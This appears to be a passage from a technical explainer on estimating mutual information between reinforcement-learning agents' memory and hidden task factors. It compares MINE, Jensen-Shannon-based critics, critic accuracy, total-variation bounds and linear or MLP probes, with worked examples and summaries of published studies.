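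The table gives the correlations between MI and return. Linear correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and rank correlation measures only whether agents with higher MI tend to have higher returns.

| Task | Linear, all cells | Rank, all cells | Linear, lowest and highest single cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
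| Stochastic T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.67 |

All of these correlations are positive, but they combine measurements from different stages of training. Any two quantities that improve with training will be correlated across such measurements, even if neither affects the other. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that memory that tracks the hidden state more closely causes higher returns.

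An agent can also act optimally in the T-Maze with memory well below the 5-bit threshold. It only has to remember one bit, the location of the treasure, and go right until it sees "junction". Even counting what the current observation reveals about position, this agent's memory would carry only about 1.3 bits about the belief. The successful agents probably carried more because they had to learn the Q-function. The treasure is worth more from 10 steps away than from 40, so predicting the return accurately requires keeping track of position. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does. An algorithm that learns a policy directly might produce agents that succeed with far fewer bits.

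### Checking the estimate against a known answer

The deterministic T-Maze is useful because the highest possible MI is known. A 50-step corridor has 51 positions and the treasure can be in two places, so there are 102 states before the episode ends. An optimal agent visits them equally often, and the correct belief is always certain about the current one. The MI therefore can't exceed the entropy of the belief, which is $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The estimates for the best agents reached about 6.5 bits.

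The 100-step maze has 202 states, so the mutual information can be at most 7.66 bits. The estimates reached about 7.0, so the gap grew from about 0.2 bits to about 0.7. This could mean that MINE underestimated the information or that the agents partly lost count of their steps, and the check can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers expect estimates on other tasks to be similarly close to the true values, but acknowledge that this would be hard to verify with large or continuous state spaces.

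The rise in MI is an imperfect measure of learning. An agent that always takes the same route through the deterministic maze produces at most 102 different memory vectors, one for each state. If these vectors all differ, even in the tenth decimal place, the memory determines the belief and the true MI is the full 6.67 bits. In exact arithmetic, this could hold even for a network with random weights. A critic of limited size, trained on 10,000 samples, won't detect such tiny differences, so the rising curves may partly reflect how clearly the memory separates the states, and not only how much information it contains. Clear separation is arguably what matters to an agent, since the layers that choose its actions also have to read the memory, but MI by definition doesn't measure it.

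### Variables that don't affect reward

A network could score well by storing everything it sees. To test for this, Lambrechts and colleagues added either one or four useless variables to the tasks. Each took a random step at every time step and had no effect on the reward or on anything else in the environment, but the agent received a noisy reading of it. They then estimated the memory's MI with the belief about the useful variables and with the belief about the useless ones.

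For the GRU, mutual information (MI) with the useful variables rose during training, and MI with the useless ones fell. In the T-Maze, both kept changing long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. These opposite trends are better evidence of selective memory than the correlations with return are, because a network that was just getting better at storing its inputs would show a rise in both. The other cells mostly behaved the same way, except for the BRC in the T-Maze. Its MI with the useless variable did not fall even when there was only one. With four useless variables, its MI with the useful variables did not increase, and its return stayed low.

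With four useless variables in the T-Maze, the GRU's memory still carried more bits about them at the end of training than about the maze, because they are random walks, whose entropy grows as they spread out over time. By step 50, the latest noisy reading of one such variable provides about 3.6 bits about the correct belief, without any memory of earlier readings. Four of them provide about 14 bits, over twice as much as there is to know about the whole maze. A researcher therefore can't conclude that friction matters more to an agent than mass because its activations carry more bits about friction. It makes more sense to compare each factor's MI with its own maximum, or to look at how that MI changes during training.

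### Histories from other policies

MI could also rise during training just because the policy takes the agent to more states. An untrained agent that never gets past the first ten squares of the T-Maze visits only 20 states, so its memory can carry at most 4.3 bits about the belief.

Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the estimates for the GRU after replacing between 0% and 100% of the agent's actions with random ones, in increments of 20%. MI rose during training at every level of randomness, but it was lower when more actions were random. When all actions were random, the agent's learned policy had no influence on which histories entered the data, so the rise must come from changes in how the network processes those histories. They tested only the GRU, one of the five cells, to save computing time.

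The study has other limits. The researchers did only four training runs per setting and plotted the averages with the lowest and highest values. The tasks were small, and the researchers had to know their exact rules to compute the belief. All the agents used the same learning algorithm. The researchers also never altered an agent's memory to see whether its actions changed, so the results don't show that the agents used the information.

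### Comparing agents with an exact optimal solution

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, had asked a similar question without estimating MI. They trained LSTM networks on tasks in which a hidden quantity changes between episodes but stays fixed within each one. In ten tasks, the networks predicted the next observation, such as the next toss of a coin with unknown bias. Four were two-armed bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. The optimal strategy for these tasks is known exactly. For a bandit that gives a reward of either 1 or 0, an optimal player only has to remember the number of wins and losses on each lever.

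The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. To compare their internal states, Mikulik and colleagues gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small network to translate the state of one into the state of the other. They measured how far the translated state was from the real one and checked whether the second agent, given the translated state, produced the same output as the first.

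Translating from the LSTM to the optimal agent worked well on both measures, but translating in the other direction often gave wrong outputs. The researchers think this is because the LSTM's memory contained more than it needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the optimal agent in the same state, but they may put the LSTM in two different states. A translation can't produce both from the optimal agent's single state. Estimating MI with the belief wouldn't detect the extra information, because a memory of the exact order of the tosses carries just as many bits about the belief as a memory of only the counts.

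Mikulik and colleagues also tested untrained networks. On the bandit tasks, the translated states were often about as accurate for these networks as for trained ones. They suggest that a large recurrent network with random weights tends to map every history to a different memory state, which they call a "reservoir effect". The translator can then compute the counts from the memory, which is effectively a record of all the inputs. This is the same problem as in the T-Maze, but here it appeared in an actual experiment.

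### Later tests

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, found a similar effect of training in simulations of mouse experiments where a smell signals that a reward will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, no reward arrives on 10% of trials, so a mouse that is still waiting can't be sure whether one is coming. The researchers trained GRUs only to predict future reward, then used linear regression to predict the belief from their activations. The regression explained 61% and 67% of the variance of the belief in the two versions, compared with 38% and 41% before training. The training target was a single number, while the belief covered 25 states, so the networks had learned more about the belief than their target directly specified.

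However, networks with only two units predicted reward just as well even though their activations resembled the belief much less, so the task did not require a belief-like memory. Large untrained networks also did fairly well on the regression. Trained and untrained networks differed most clearly in how their memory changed over time. After a smell, the correct belief takes at least 14 time steps to return to its resting value if no reward comes, but after a reward it takes only about 10. Every trained network's memory also took longer to settle after a smell than after a reward, while the untrained networks' memory did not. The networks predicted rewards but took no actions, so the study extends the idea to a different setting and does not replicate the T-Maze results.

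If beliefs help, designers could train the memory to encode them. Lambrechts and colleagues proposed adding the MINE bound to the training objective, so that training would raise the network's MI with the belief. *Belief-State RWKV* tried a simpler version on a small guessing task, training the memory to match the mean and variance of the correct belief. Under noisier observations than those in training, average return fell from 0.650 to 0.634. With three training runs per model, this difference could easily be noise, but it gives no sign that supervising the belief helps.

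Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that memory needs to encode only the part of the belief that the best action depends on, so the full belief may be the wrong target. In their setting, this part is the "co-state", which measures how much the lowest achievable future cost would change if each state variable changed slightly. They used an algorithm that learns a policy directly to train agents with six kinds of recurrent cell to stabilise a simulated system with one hidden variable. They then tried to predict the state and the co-state from the memory with linear regression.

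The regression predicted the state well, with an average R² between 0.81 and 0.96 depending on the cell, so memory can track hidden variables without Q-learning. The evidence that memory also encodes the co-state was weaker. A linear regression on the true state alone predicts the co-state with an R² of 0.87, and only one of the six cells clearly exceeded what state tracking would give. When Leeftink and colleagues trained the memory to encode the co-state, five of the six exceeded that level. This training also improved returns on simulated humanoid robots.

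Mutual information can't always distinguish a memory that encodes the estimated state from one that encodes the estimated co-state. For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the estimated co-state is a fixed matrix times the estimated state. If that matrix is invertible, both memories have the same mutual information with the belief.

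## Scoring by a classifier: the Jensen-Shannon estimator and critic accuracy

An MI estimate in nats has no fixed maximum, so it can be hard to interpret. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) compared seven ways of training a network to turn small images into vectors of 64 numbers. MINE estimates of how much information the vectors contained about the images ranged from 6 to 102. The vectors that a linear classifier could sort into categories most accurately had an estimate of 45, which could not be recognised as a good result from the number alone.

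Some researchers therefore train the critic as an ordinary classifier that labels pairs as true or shuffled, and report a score with a fixed range. For the SEGAR simulator, Hjelm and colleagues proposed using the critic's accuracy to score how well an agent "understands" the factors. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect critic scores 1, regardless of the representation's size. This score is steadier than an estimate in nats and looks easier to compare, but it doesn't measure an amount of information.

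### Cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The critic gives each pair a score $T$, also called a logit. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(T) = 1/(1+e^{-T})$, converts the score into a probability that the pair is true, so a score of 0 means 50%. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln(\text{probability given to the correct label})$ over an equal mix of true and shuffled pairs. The cross-entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, if the critic gives every pair a probability of 50%, and it falls to zero if the critic always gives the correct label a probability of 100%.

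Usually no critic can reach zero, because some shuffled pairs look exactly like true ones. Write $p$ for the joint distribution and $q$ for the product of the marginals, as before. In an equal mix, a fraction $p/(p+q)$ of the pairs with a given representation and factor value are true, and the best critic outputs exactly this probability. Its score is then

$$T^*(z,f) = \ln\frac{p(z,f)}{q(z,f)}$$

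This is the same log density ratio that MINE's critic learns, but without the arbitrary constant. It is also called pointwise mutual information. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) notes that the best classifiers for several common objectives are functions of it.

The lowest possible cross-entropy depends on how much $p$ and $q$ overlap. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures this by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

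$$D_{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)$$

It is symmetric, and it is always finite because $m$ is positive wherever $p$ or $q$ is. To see how it relates to classification, treat the label, "true" or "shuffled", as a random variable $Y$. Before seeing the pair, the critic is uncertain by $H(Y) = \ln 2$. The MI between the label and the pair is the average divergence between the distribution of pairs for each label and the overall distribution $m$, which is exactly the formula above. It also equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z,F)$, and the remaining uncertainty, $H(Y \mid Z,F)$, is the best critic's cross-entropy. Therefore

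$$D_{JS}(p,q) = \ln 2 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}$$

Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, also show that an imperfect critic's expected cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the critic's. This excess is never negative, so $\ln 2$ minus any critic's expected cross-entropy is at most $D_{JS}$, and better training brings this estimate closer to $D_{JS}$.

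The divergence is zero if the representation and the factor are independent, and $\ln 2$ nats, or 1 bit, if true and shuffled pairs never overlap. It measures how much a pair reveals about its label, true or shuffled, rather than how much the representation reveals about the ball. In the earlier example, "light" or "heavy" can be read off the activations with 90% accuracy. The reading agrees with the mass in 90% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled ones, so the best critic assigns agreeing pairs a probability of $0.9/1.4 \approx 0.64$ of being true and disagreeing pairs $0.1/0.6 \approx 0.17$. Its cross-entropy is 0.59 nats, which makes the divergence 0.10 nats, or 0.15 bits, while the MI between the reading and the mass is 0.53 bits.

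### The Deep InfoMax objective

Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues developed Deep InfoMax, a method that trains a network to turn images into vectors that keep as much information about the images as possible. They only wanted to increase the information and didn't need its exact value, so they could replace MINE's bound with one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The critic maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[-\text{sp}(-T)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}[\text{sp}(T)], \qquad \text{sp}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$$

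The function sp is softplus. Since $-\text{sp}(-T) = \ln\sigma(T)$ and $-\text{sp}(T) = \ln(1-\sigma(T))$, the first term is the average log probability of the correct label for true pairs, and the second is the same for shuffled pairs. Cross-entropy weights each group by one half and reverses the sign, so the objective is $-2$ times the cross-entropy. The objective's maximum is $2D_{JS} - \ln 4$.

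The formula comes from *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), a paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The same mathematics applies when true pairs replace the real images and shuffled pairs replace the artificial ones.

This objective ranges from $-\ln 4 \approx -1.39$, for independent variables, up to 0. Adding $\ln 4$ and halving the result gives the divergence. For example, if the activations perfectly encode whether a mass is light or heavy, the best value is $-0.95$ and the divergence is 0.22 nats, or 0.31 bits.

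In *Leveraging Mutual Information for Asymmetric Learning under Partial Observability* (2024), Nguyen, Dinh and colleagues applied this objective to agents in tasks with hidden factors. In one task, two blocks look the same from above, and a robot has to push the only one that can move. During training, they had the simulator's full state, and they used the objective to make one encoder's features informative about that state and another's informative about the observation. They correctly describe the objective as a lower bound on MI, but the bound doesn't show how much information there is, because the objective is never positive and MI is never negative.

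Both terms of the softplus objective are plain averages, so its minibatch gradients are unbiased and need no correction such as MINE's moving average. The objective also limits the influence of any single pair during training. Suppose a minibatch contains 100 shuffled pairs, and the critic gives one of them a score of 10 and the rest 0. In the Donsker-Varadhan bound, each shuffled pair's influence on the gradient is proportional to $e^T$, so the high-scoring pair accounts for 99.6% of the total. In the softplus objective, each shuffled pair's influence is proportional to $\sigma(T)$, which never exceeds 1, and the same pair accounts for about 2%.

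Hjelm and colleagues saw this difference when they trained Deep InfoMax with both objectives. Using fewer shuffled pairs per true pair had little effect on the Jensen-Shannon version but made the Donsker-Varadhan version highly unstable. They judged the results by how well a classifier could use the finished vectors, so the experiment shows that the Jensen-Shannon version trained more steadily but does not show that its measurements were more accurate.

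### Three outputs of one critic

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, classify estimators by both the loss that trains the critic and the formula applied to its scores. Two papers can therefore use the same Jensen-Shannon loss and report different quantities. Subtracting the cross-entropy from $\ln 2$ estimates the divergence. Averaging the scores over true pairs estimates the MI, because the optimal critic's score is the log density ratio, and MI is the average of that log ratio over true pairs. Critic accuracy is the fraction of pairs labelled correctly when every pair with a positive score is labelled "true".

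For the best possible critic, the three outputs are as follows:

| Output | No information | Mass readable with 90% accuracy | Mass encoded perfectly | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| MI from the scores | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | None |
| Critic accuracy | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 |

*DEMI* (2020) takes the second route. It trains a true-versus-shuffled classifier with cross-entropy, then averages the logits over a separate set of true pairs. If the classifier is imperfect, this average can be too high or too low. Suppose the activations encode the mass perfectly, so that matching pairs are twice as common among true pairs as among shuffled ones. The correct logit for matching pairs is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An overconfident classifier that gives them a logit of 1 would produce an MI estimate of 1 nat,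 or 1.44 bits, even though the mass has only 1 bit of entropy.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) shows how to get a valid lower bound from the same critic. It adds 1 to every score and puts the results into the bound that MINE-f uses:

$$I(Z;F) \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}[e^{T}]$$

If the overconfident critic gives mismatched pairs a very low score, this comes to $1 + 1 - 0.5e \approx 0.64$ nats, which is below 0.69. But the estimate now includes the exponential again, so it is again sensitive to a few high-scoring shuffled pairs.

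This kind of overconfidence doesn't affect accuracy, because the critic's labels depend only on the sign of its scores. The critic labels a matching pair correctly whether it gives the pair a score of 0.1 or 10. Accuracy does depend on the cutoff, which is the score at which a pair is equally common in both distributions. Nowozin and colleagues derived the cutoff for several training objectives, and for the sigmoid critic it is 0. A critic trained with the Donsker-Varadhan bound has no fixed cutoff, because its scores include an arbitrary constant. That constant could make every score positive, and with a cutoff of 0 the critic would then label every pair "true" and be right half the time.

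### From cross-entropy to a guaranteed number of bits

The divergence has a maximum of 1 bit, and MI has none, so the two can't be equal in general. Dorent and colleagues found the best possible guarantee that one gives about the other. It uses the function

$$g(y) = \ln 2 - \tfrac12\left[(1+e^{-y})\ln(1+e^{-y}) + y\,e^{-y}\right]$$

This function rises from 0 at $y = 0$ towards $\ln 2$ as $y$ grows. They prove that $D_{JS} \le g(I)$, where $I$ is the MI in nats. Since $g$ always increases, it has an inverse, which they call $\Xi$. Applying the inverse to a critic's cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}$ gives the guarantee:

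$$\Xi(\ln 2 - \mathcal{L}) \;\le\; \Xi(D_{JS}) \;\le\; I(Z;F)$$

So training the critic to classify better also raises a lower bound on MI.

In their proof, Dorent and colleagues find the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence possible for a given Jensen-Shannon divergence. They use a 2011 theorem by Harremoës and Vajda to reduce the problem to distributions with only two outcomes, such as two biased coins. They then show that the smallest value occurs when one coin always lands the same way.

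A shorter argument uses the log density ratio of a pair, $t = \ln(p/q)$. The second half of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is an average over shuffled pairs, but it can be rewritten as an average over true pairs, each weighted by $q/p = e^{-t}$. Shuffled pairs that never occur among the true ones must be added separately, and each contributes $\ln 2$. After collecting the terms, the whole divergence is the average of a function $g(t)$ over true pairs. The slope of $g$ is $\tfrac12 e^{-t}\ln(1+e^t)$, which falls as $t$ rises, so $g$ is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $g(t)$ is then at most $g$ of the average $t$. The average $t$ over true pairs is the MI, so the divergence is at most $g(\text{MI})$.

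By the same argument, the bound equals the MI if every true pair has the same density ratio. This happens when the representation perfectly encodes a factor with $k$ equally likely values. All true pairs then match, and matching pairs are $k$ times as common among true pairs as among shuffled ones, so the bound is exactly $\ln k$ nats. When the ratio varies, the bound is lower than the MI. For the mass that someone can read with 90% accuracy, the bound is 0.44 bits and the MI is 0.53 bits.

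There is no simple formula for $\Xi$, so a researcher has to invert $g$ numerically. Dorent and colleagues also offer an approximation:

$$\Xi(x) \approx 1.15\,\ln\frac{\ln 2 + x}{\ln 2 - x}$$

This is convenient as a training objective, but it isn't itself a guaranteed bound. For a perfectly encoded light-or-heavy mass, it gives 1.07 bits.

The guarantee applies to the critic's expected cross-entropy on new pairs, since memorised pairs could produce a "bound" above the true MI. Even with new pairs, small errors matter more when MI is high, because $g$ becomes almost flat. If the critic's cross-entropy is 0.01 nats higher than it could be, the bound falls by about 0.05 bits for a perfectly encoded factor with two values, and by about half a bit for one with 100 values. In tests with Gaussian variables, the bound still fluctuated much less than MINE's estimates at high MI, though it fell further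 below the true value at low MI.

### The best possible accuracy

Accuracy has an exact formula of its own. To label as many pairs correctly as possible, the critic should answer "true" if a pair is more common among true pairs than among shuffled ones, and "shuffled" otherwise. In an equal mix, it is then right with probability

$$A_{\text{best}} = \tfrac12\sum_{z,f}\max(p,q)$$

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so $\max(p,q) = \tfrac12(p+q) + \tfrac12|p-q|$. The probabilities in $p$ and in $q$ each add up to 1, which gives

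$$A_{\text{best}} = \tfrac12\left(1 + TV\right), \qquad TV = \tfrac12\sum_{z,f}|p-q|$$

Here $TV$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) uses the same steps to show that if a classifier has expected accuracy $A$, the distance between real and generated data is at least $2A - 1$.

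In the 90% example, agreeing pairs make up 0.9 of the true pairs and 0.5 of the shuffled ones, so the total variation distance is 0.4 and the best accuracy is 0.70.

If the representation and the factor are independent, the distance is zero and no critic can beat chance except by luck. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) uses the same relation to test whether two variables are independent given a third. With a finite set of test pairs, a researcher has to allow for lucky guesses. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) does this by adding the share of correct labels in each class, then subtracting 1 and a margin for sampling error.

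For example, suppose the critic correctly labels all 1,000 true pairs and 500 of 1,000 shuffled pairs. The estimated distance is $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. At 95% confidence the margin is $1.645\sqrt{0.25/1000} \approx 0.026$, so the distance is at least 0.474 and the best accuracy is at least 0.737. The calculation requires independent test pairs, so they should come from different episodes.

### What a perfect representation scores

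Suppose a factor has $k$ equally likely values and the representation encodes it perfectly. All true pairs match. A shuffled pair matches by chance with probability $1/k$, and the critic can't tell these pairs from true ones. Its best strategy is to label every matching pair "true", which is right for all of the true pairs and for $1 - 1/k$ of the shuffled ones. The average is

$$A_{\text{best}} = 1 - \frac{1}{2k}$$

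The MI is $\log_2 k$ bits, so the two measures grow very differently:

| Equally likely values, $k$ | MI (bits) | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Best critic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.9375 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.969 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.994 | 0.9995 |

Accuracy saturates as mutual information increases. The first bit raises it to 0.25 above chance, while going from 6.6 bits to 10 adds less than 0.005. This is a particular problem if the critic receives all the factors at once. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares and, independently, equally likely to be light or heavy. An agent that encodes the square perfectly but not the mass can score 0.995. If it also encodes the mass perfectly, there are 200 equally likely combinations and the best accuracy is 0.9975. The full bit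 gained about a hidden factor raises the score by only 0.0025. A critic that mislabels 1% of pairs because of imperfect training could easily hide this difference.

Mutual information in bits is easier to combine across factors than critic accuracy. If two factors are independent and the representation encodes both perfectly, its mutual information with the pair is the sum of its mutual information with each. Accuracies don't add this way. If each factor has two values, the critic scores 0.75 on each factor alone and 0.875 on both together.

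The table also shows that an agent with perfect knowledge of a two-valued factor, such as the ball's mass, scores only 0.75. Neither a better agent nor a better critic could raise this score, because some shuffled pairs match by chance. A reader who treats accuracy like a school mark would probably mistake 0.75 for a mediocre grasp of the mass.

The ceiling is lower still if the values are not equally likely. If 90% of the balls are heavy, a shuffled pair matches with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and a perfect representation scores only 0.59. A continuous factor such as velocity can score 1 if the representation determines it exactly. An agent that scores 0.9 on velocity and 0.75 on mass may therefore represent the mass perfectly and the velocity only roughly.

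### Comparing agents on the same factor

A defender of critic accuracy can reply that these ceilings don't matter if researchers use the score only to compare agents on the same factor. Chance and the ceiling are the same for all agents if the factor has the same distribution in each agent's data. Researchers can also rescale the score so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1. For the light-or-heavy mass, an accuracy of 0.70 becomes $(0.70 - 0.50)/(0.75 - 0.50) = 0.8$.

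This reply works well for such a simple factor. If someone can read the mass off the activations with accuracy $a$ for both light and heavy balls, the best critic accuracy is $(a + 0.5)/2$. Critic accuracy, divergence and MI always rise as the mass becomes easier to read, so they rank the agents in the same order.

For more complicated factors, Hjelm and colleagues tested the relation between the divergence and MI by simulation when they introduced Deep InfoMax. They generated random joint distributions for pairs of variables with 8 to 128 values each, 1,000 at a time, and computed both quantities exactly. The distributions with the highest MI also tended to have the highest divergence, but the relation was only approximately monotonic. Random distributions also may not resemble the ways agents encode physical factors.

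The order can reverse even for the same factor. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be on any of 1,024 squares. One agent's activations reveal the exact square at a random 20% of time steps and nothing about position the rest of the time. Another agent's activations always reveal whether the ball is in the left or right half, and nothing more. The first agent's representation carries $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ bits about position and the second's carries 1 bit, but the best critic accuracy is 0.60 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

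The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks the two agents in the same order as accuracy, with 0.20 bits for the first and 0.31 bits for the second. The bound of Dorent and colleagues also gives this order, with 0.61 bits and 1 bit. All three measures are higher for a little information at every time step than for a lot of information at a few. This may even be the better ranking if the agent has to steer the ball continuously, but it is not a ranking by amount of information. A researcher could get that ranking by averaging the same critics' scores over true pairs, which would give 2 bits for the first agent and 1 bit for the second if both critics had learned the density ratio accurately.

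## Decoding each factor separately with a trained probe

If the critic receives all the factors at once, its accuracy can be high even when the agent doesn't encode one of them. In the earlier example, the critic could still score 0.995 for an agent that encoded the ball's square but not its mass. A probe predicts one factor at a time, so a probe for mass would be right 50% of the time if the agent encodes only the square, and 100% if it also encodes the mass.

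Researchers who favour probes usually want them to be simple, because activations affect an agent's actions only through the layers that take them as input, and those layers are often small. If extracting the mass takes a large network and a million labelled examples, the agent's own layers probably can't do it, even if the activations contain a full bit of information about the mass.

### How a probe works

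A linear probe predicts the factor as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $\hat f = w \cdot z + c$. Ridge regression, the most common version, chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (f_i - w \cdot z_i - c)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in a few activations. If the factor takes discrete values, such as light and heavy, the probe is instead a linear classifier, which converts weighted sums into probabilities.

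A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two layers of units between the activations and the prediction. Suppose one activation equals the ball's velocity, positive to the right and negative to the left, and both directions are equally common. A linear probe can recover the velocity perfectly but can't recover the speed, because fast balls produce both the highest and the lowest activations. An MLP can recover the speed by learning to ignore the sign.

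For a continuous factor, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}$$

This is the share of the factor's variance that the probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average $\bar f$. It can be negative on new data.

The probe has to be scored on data it was not trained on. A linear probe on 64 activations has 65 adjustable numbers, so it can usually fit 65 masses exactly even if the activations have nothing to do with mass. As with the MI estimators, the test data should also come from different episodes from the training data, so that the probe can't score well by memorising which mass goes with which layout of sand.

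How a researcher encodes the factor also matters. An angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ when an object turns past a certain point, and a linear probe can't fit the jump. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle avoids this problem.

### From a probe's score to bits

A probe that outputs probabilities also gives a lower bound on MI. This bound, the Barber-Agakov bound that Lee and colleagues used for robot movements, equals the factor's entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy. It holds because the cross-entropy exceeds $H(F \mid Z)$ by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the probe's. This divergence is never negative, so a poor probe can only make the bound too low, if the researcher measures its cross-entropy on enough new data.

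For the mass that someone can read off the activations with 90% accuracy, a probe that gives each guess a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bound is 0.53 bits, which equals the MI. A probe that makes the same guesses but gives each one 99.9% has a cross-entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, because whenever it is wrong, it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.1%. Its bound is therefore close to zero, even though its accuracy is still 90%.

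Many probes output a single number and no probabilities. To get a bound from one of these, a researcher can treat each prediction as the centre of a Gaussian whose variance is the probe's mean squared error. If the factor has variance $\sigma^2$, that error is $(1-R^2)\sigma^2$, and the cross-entropy is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e(1-R^2)\sigma^2)$. A Gaussian factor has entropy $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Subtracting gives

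$$I(Z;F) \ge -\tfrac12 \log_2(1-R^2)$$

An $R^2$ of 0.9 therefore implies at least 1.66 bits of mutual information. This bound requires the factor to be Gaussian, but not the probe's errors.

An $R^2$ of 0.75 implies a bound of 1 bit, and each halving of the typical error adds another bit. Going from 0.99 to 0.9975 therefore adds as much to the bound as going from 0 to 0.75.

Other factors have less entropy than a Gaussian with the same variance, so the formula overstates the guarantee. If the factor is equally likely to be anywhere in a fixed range, the overstatement is 0.25 bits, and an $R^2$ of 0.9 guarantees only 1.41 bits. The formula fails badly for a mass that is either light or heavy, where it gives 3.3 bits for an $R^2$ of 0.99 even though the factor's entropy is 1 bit.

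### How powerful should a probe be?

Researchers who study language models have argued the most about how to interpret a probe's accuracy. They often train probes to predict a word's part of speech from a network's activations. A powerful probe might score well because it learned the task from its training labels, not because the network already represented parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how readily a probe memorises its task. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have encoded these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their experiments, linear probes and MLPs predicted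 parts of speech about equally well, but MLPs were much better at the control task and so were much less selective.

For the ball, a researcher could divide the floor into squares and mark each square "light" or "heavy" at random. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on the real mass and 60% on these arbitrary marks, while an MLP scores 92% on the mass and 89% on the marks. The linear probe's result is better evidence that the agent encodes mass in a form that is easy to read, because the MLP could have reached 92% by memorising.

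In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead against restricting the probe. If the goal is to estimate MI, the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on new data, because it gives the tightest bound. They also pointed out that, by the data-processing inequality, a network's activations can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does. A strong enough probe could recover parts of speech from the raw text, so its success on the activations shows only that the network didn't discard the information.

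This objection applies to a ball's position, which a strong probe could read from the image, but it is weaker for a hidden factor such as mass. The current image doesn't show the mass, so if any probe can recover it from the agent's memory, the memory must contain information from earlier images. That information may still be only a jumbled record of those images, as in the untrained networks that Mikulik and colleagues tested.

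Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offered a definition that accommodates both sides in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to F) = H_{\mathcal V}(F) - H_{\mathcal V}(F \mid Z)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(F \mid Z)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve from the representation, and $H_{\mathcal V}(F)$ is the lowest achievable without the representation. Usable information equals MI if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, and measures what a linear probe can extract if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors.

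Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Suppose two activations are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the ball is heavy exactly when they are equal. Together they carry 1 bit about the mass, but none of it is usable by a linear classifier. If the network's next layer multiplies the two activations, a linear classifier can read the mass from the product. The linearly usable information has then risen from 0 to 1 bit, while the MI is still 1 bit because it doesn't depend on how easily the mass can be decoded.

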